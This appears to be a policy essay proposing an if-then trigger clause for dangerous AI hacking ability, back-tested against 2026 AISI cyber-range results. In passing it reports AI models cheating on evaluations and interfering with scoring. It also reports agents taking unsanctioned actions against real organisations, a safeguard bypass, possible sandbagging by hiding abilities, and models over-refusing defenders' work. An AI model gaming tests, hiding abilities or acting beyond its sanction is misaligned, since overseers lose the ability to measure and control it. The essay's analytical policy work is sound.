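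The lack of an accepted trigger is a harder problem. A court's award of damages would match the harm closely but could take years. Using total industry-wide losses would avoid arguments about which company was to blame but weaken each company's incentive to be careful. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would be quick to check but might not indicate a catastrophe.

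Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which the money moves into escrow after a technical failure and a court later decides whether to release it. This keeps the money safe during the dispute, and a false alarm would only delay its return to investors. But victims would still have to wait for the court, and they would receive nothing if a disaster happened without the specified failure. The pandemic bonds' multiple conditions created the same problem.

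The payment would hardly matter in the worst disasters, and it would be useless if nearly everyone died. A pool of $500 million is half the smallest financial loss that California counts as catastrophic, and at most 0.25 percent of the economic damage that OpenAI considers severe.

Reti and Weil argue that the bonds would still help prevent disasters, including extinction, by rewarding safer developers beforehand. But an investor can lose only the principal, whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the bond's price reflects how likely the trigger is and barely reflects how bad the worst outcomes are. Investors also have no reason to ask for extra interest to cover the risk of extinction, because they would be dead. The bonds could reduce that risk only if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent extinction. Better security might do both, but a filter that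 stops novices from getting help with weapons would do little against a model that had escaped its developer's control.

A catastrophe bond of this kind also wouldn't enforce an if-then commitment, because it pays after a disaster, whereas a capability threshold is meant to prevent one. A closer equivalent, inferred from the insurance structure, would be a deposit that a developer loses if it reaches a threshold and goes ahead without the promised safeguards. If waiting 60 days for the safeguards would cost $5 million a day, the developer would save $300 million by breaking its promise, so the deposit would have to be larger than that, and larger still if the developer thought it might escape detection. The developer could keep its deposit and still save the $300 million by reporting that its model was below the threshold, so someone else would have to decide whether the model had reached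 it.

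## What would a better-written AI trigger look like?

Autonomous hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability in company policies to write a trigger for, because testers can count how often a model takes control of a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published such counts in 2026, so a drafter can test a clause against real results, as insurers test theirs against past storms.

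AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges, and it has published results for three of them:

- *The Last Ones* is a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. AISI planted a 32-step route to full control, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.
- *Cooling Tower* simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in seven steps.
- *Zero Energy* is the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. It follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI planted no way in.

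### An example clause

The clause below is an invented example that specifies much the same elements as the MultiCat bond's trigger.

| Element | Term |
|---|---|
| Danger covered | Given only a general goal, a model can take control of a well-configured company network that no security team is watching |
| Index | Successful runs out of ten on a simulated network |
| Outside tester | A government institute that builds the networks, keeps them secret and checks the record of every successful run |
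| Number of runs | The first ten that finish; the tester replaces any run that an unrelated fault cuts short |
| Success rate | Three in ten |
| Cost limit | $1,000 of model use per run, at public prices |
| Help allowed | Standard tools and a connection to the outer edge of the network, but no passwords, hints or human steering |
| Safeguards setting | Refusals and filters switched off |
| Warning level | Three successes on a weakly defended network, by any developer's model |
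| Full level | Three successes on a hardened network with automated defences and no planted route, or the developer's own finding that its model can do this |
| Response to a warning | Within 60 days, every developer under the clause publishes a plan for stronger safeguards and starts work on it |
| Response at the full level | The developer gives the model only to vetted defenders until an outside panel accepts a written argument that its safeguards are adequate |
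| Decision deadline | 21 days for the tester and 30 for the panel, with no general release in the meantime; a reserve tester takes over if the first is late |
| Flawed test | If a flaw made the test easier, failures stand and successes count for 60 days while the tester repeats it; if a flaw made it harder, successes stand and failures clear nothing |
| Saturated test | Once a model succeeds in nine of ten runs, the level stays in force and the tester builds a harder network for a new, higher level |
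| Review date | 1 June 2027, then every six months; changes don't affect models already under test |

The tester switches the safeguards off because the index is supposed to measure the model's ability. If the safeguards stayed on, a model with strong filters might never meet the trigger, and its developer would never have to show that the filters work.

The cost limit is in dollars rather than tokens because attackers have to pay for computing, and the price per token varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model.

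Low token limits also understate a model's ability. AISI caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend but would be a poor choice for a trigger, which should reflect the most a model can do.

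Checking the records matters because AISI reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Cheating can be hard to define in a hacking test, because finding an unexpected route is part of the skill. A workable rule would count any route through the simulated network but exclude attempts in which the model interfered with the software that runs or scores the test.

### The clause applied to 2026

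Anyone drafting the levels now already knows the results, so a back-test can expose bad drafting but can't show that the clause would have worked if written in advance.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Result | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | *The Last Ones*, 3 of 10; *Cooling Tower*, none | Warning |
| About the start of May | GPT-5.5 | *The Last Ones*, 2 of 10; *Cooling Tower*, none | None |
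| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | *The Last Ones*, 6 of 10; *Cooling Tower*, 3 of 10 | Warning |
| May | GPT-5.5, later figure | *The Last Ones*, 3 of 10 | Warning |
| 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | *Zero Energy*, none | None |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | *Zero Energy*, 11 of 11 completed runs | Full, provisionally |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | *Zero Energy*, 12 of 12 | Full, provisionally |

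The April result comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the first GPT-5.5 result comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The December results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the run counts are in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September. If that rating counts as the developer's own finding, the warning would have come nearly five months before the full level. Developers would have had to publish their plans by June.

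If only outside results counted, the gap looks longer, at nearly eight months, but the full level would have been met too late, because AISI published its *Zero Energy* results 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The example clause therefore lets a developer's own finding meet the full level. This still depends on the developer being honest, as OpenAI was here.

A better clause would require the tester to have the hardened network ready before the clause takes effect. AISI took five months to design, build and secure *Zero Energy*. If AISI started after the Mythos Preview result in April, the range would have been ready around September, when GPT-6 Astra was already coming out.

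AISI didn't expect to need a replacement so soon. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The same article dates the GPT-6.2 Astra tests to 10–13 November. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results two weeks later. The clause would have delayed the release until AISI reported, which could have been any time up to 1 December.

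If the warning applied to each developer separately, OpenAI's duty would have depended on which of GPT-5.5's two results was used. It would have had no duty at two successes in ten, but would have had to start preparing at three. The clause avoids this by making a warning from any model's result apply to every developer, much as an industry-loss trigger uses the whole market's losses. It also counts only the first ten completed runs, so a tester can't repeat the test until it gets the answer it wants.

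The April tests also had a smaller budget than the clause allows. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving. At Opus 4.6's prices, the clause's $1,000 would have bought nearly twelve times as many tokens. The warning would still stand, because the tighter limit made success harder.

In the example clause, the April warning means that developers should prepare for a model that can break into a hardened network. One arrived within five months, so in that sense the warning was not a false alarm. Sceptics had a good case if the warning meant that Mythos Preview itself was too dangerous to release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that they accused Anthropic of exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 available to the public, while Anthropic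 restricted Mythos Preview to a small group.

### What an imperfect test counts for

The December test had a setup error. AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network, but they began with access to some internal systems, like an attacker who had already gained a foothold. They still had no login credentials.

A clause that allowed only a connection to the network's outer edge would, if read literally, exclude all 23 successes. They would all count if the clause required only that a model "solve *Zero Energy*", even though the test was easier than the parties had agreed. Neither result is sensible, because the successes are strong evidence but don't show whether the models could have got the foothold themselves.

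Under the flawed-test rule, the successes count for 60 days, until 30 January 2027, while AISI repeats the test. Thesis9 reports that the next version will separately test starting from outside and starting from a foothold, which should settle the question. The rule treats GPT-5.6 Sol differently because it failed even with the mistaken head start, which makes its failure more reassuring. However, AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed that result.

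*Zero Energy* also had no security team to notice and respond to an attack. That wasn't a mistake, so the clause has to account for it when defining the danger. The example covers only networks that nobody is watching, because a success on *Zero Energy* can't show that a model would stay hidden or do serious damage on a live network. If the clause had required active defenders, none of AISI's published range results in 2026 would have counted.

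Other differences are harder to foresee. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked the latest security updates. Both made the test easier. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. No drafter could list every such difference, so the clause depends only on whether a flaw made the test easier or harder. If the tester can't tell, successes should count provisionally, because wrongly counting a success is safer than wrongly dismissing one.

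### Changing the success rate

Suppose that a model is dangerous if it would succeed in half of all runs, and safe if it would succeed in one in ten. Luck will sometimes put either on the wrong side of the level. If the runs are independent, a ten-run test gives these errors:

| Successes needed | Missed events (dangerous models below the level) | False alarms (safe models at or above it) |
|---|---|---|
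| 1 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 38% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 95% | Almost none |

A threshold of three successes keeps both errors fairly low, but the April result was still partly luck. If Mythos Preview's true success rate was 30 percent, it would have reached that threshold in only about 62 percent of such tests.

With AISI's actual results, a level of five would have moved the warning from April to May, when the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times. With a level of eight, no result for *The Last Ones* would have triggered a warning. The outcome for the full level would have been the same at any setting, because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

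A model with a one-in-ten success rate may still be dangerous, though, because an attacker can try again. At $1,000 a run, ten attempts cost $10,000, which a criminal group could easily afford. A drafter who considers such a model dangerous could set the trigger level at a single success, but a ten-run test would still miss 35 percent of models with that success rate. Twenty-nine runs would reduce this to below 5 percent. At GPT-6 Astra's median price of $429 per success, they would cost about $12,400 in model use, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a model. But a model that succeeds only once in a hundred runs would then set off the trigger a quarter of the time.

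A model can also score zero on a task it sometimes completes. One that succeeds in a quarter of all runs would still fail ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 5 percent, a tester would need 59 runs without a success.

Counting steps instead of completed attacks would give more information from each run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in *The Last Ones*, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16. A warning set at half the steps could have given about two more months' notice. But this works only if the tester has planted a route and can list its steps, so it would be hard on a network like *Zero Energy*.

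The cost limit can change the result too. GPT-6 Astra's median success cost $429, so at most five of its 11 successes would have counted under a $200 limit. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would still have counted, because their median cost was $168. A clause with the lower limit might have been triggered only by the later model.

### One index or several

If the warning had required three successes on both *The Last Ones* and *Cooling Tower*, Mythos Preview would have triggered it in May instead of April. GPT-5.5 would not have triggered it on the published results. Mythos Preview failed *Cooling Tower* in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial controls. So the second test would have delayed the warning without measuring the ability it was meant to test.

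The choice between "and" and "or" also matters at the full level. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any "Elite" ones. Suppose the second condition were to solve one Elite challenge. Despite its perfect record on *Zero Energy*, GPT-6 Astra would be below the full level if the clause joined the conditions with "and", but above it if the clause used "or". If the second condition were instead to solve 30 percent of Hard challenges, both tests would separate Astra from Sol, and the choice would make no difference.

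To see what a third test can add, take the ten-run test with a level of three, and combine it with other tests that each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and give false alarms for 10 percent of safe ones. If the errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Missed events | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 5% | 7% |
| First "or" second | 1% | 16% |
| First "and" second | 24% | 0.7% |
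| Any two of three | 6% | 2% |

The "or" rule suits the warning level, where a false alarm requires little more than some planning from a developer. The "and" rule is hard to justify at either level, because it would miss almost a quarter of dangerous models. The two-of-three rule looks best for the full level, because it cuts false alarms by more than two-thirds and barely increases missed events, even though the extra tests are worse than the first.

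As with insurance indices, combining tests helps less when they share errors. If 4 percent of dangerous models hide their abilities in every test, any combination of the tests will miss at least that 4 percent. Three tests from three organisations are more likely to have separate faults than three from AISI, but a model could hide its abilities in all of them in the same way. The example clause uses one index mainly because nobody has yet run three suitable outside tests on the same models.

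### The case for relying on judgment

Fixed tests go out of date, and cyber tests do so very quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. *Zero Energy* was out of date after one round of testing.

A saturated test can still show that a model is above a level of three in ten, but if the tester replaces it with a harder test, the same level can give a different result. The technology blog noze reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100 percent on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench and 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra would therefore be above a 50 percent level on the old test and below it on the new one. To reset the level, the tester has to run the same models on both tests and choose a level on the new test that puts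 each model on the same side as before.

Developers can also optimise against a fixed test. AISI thinks hacking ability is mostly a by-product of better reasoning, coding and autonomy, so developers can't easily lower a model's score by leaving hacking out of its training. But they could train the model to fail the test. Keeping the test secret makes this harder. AISI has published a technical report on *Zero Energy*, so anyone using that range for a trigger should probably keep later versions more private.

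The most serious objection is that a rule written in advance may require the wrong safeguard. If the full-level response required the model to refuse all hacking requests, it would also stop people who defend networks from using the model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were already complaining in August that leading models refused too much of their work, and that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

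Refusals also would not stop a model that attacks without being asked. AISI disclosed that during one of its own cyber tests, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. A developer or tester needs containment and monitoring to prevent this, so a clause that listed only filters would have missed the problem. Such a clause would also be inadequate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, because users can often remove the refusals and the developer's filters no longer apply.

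### A number that requires an argument

The alternative to a fixed list of safeguards is a safety case, which AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can instead concede that the model has this ability and argue that its safeguards are good enough.

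A trigger can combine a numerical threshold with an argument from the developer. While a model is below the full level, its developer can argue that it lacks the ability. Once the model reaches that level by breaking into a hardened network in three out of ten runs, that argument is no longer credible, and the developer has to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

| | Number alone | Argument alone | Number that requires an argument |
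|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | An outside test result | The developer's view of the risk | An outside result or the developer's own finding |
| What the developer must do | Apply a fixed list of safeguards | Argue that the risk is low | Argue that its safeguards are adequate |
| What outsiders can check | The score and the list | The reasoning, if published | The score, the deadline and the panel's decision |
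| How it is most likely to fail | An old test or the wrong safeguards | The developer always finds the risk acceptable | The panel accepts a weak argument |
| When GPT-6 Astra would have met it | 1 December | Whenever OpenAI chose | 1 September |

The GPT-6 Astra case gives some support to each side. OpenAI's judgment came months before the outside test result, so relying on the number alone would have left the model on general release for three months before any duty applied. But OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were sufficient, whereas the example clause would have required an outside panel to agree first.

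The Decoder reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in the spring, it took six hours to develop a method that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. A panel could reasonably refuse to accept an argument until an outside tester had checked the safeguards that the public would get.

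It could also require an estimate of how long the argument would remain valid. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, although AISI warns that the gap may change. Once an open model caught up, keeping the closed model away from criminals would achieve much less, and the case for giving it to defenders would be stronger.

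Even when a clause requires an argument, someone still has to decide what "adequate" means. But under the example clause, the developer must write the argument once the model reaches the level and can't release the model while the panel is undecided, so the uncertainty delays the release instead of the safeguards. The extra procedure isn't worth adding at the warning level, because a plan takes little work and any developer whose models are improving this fast should have one anyway.
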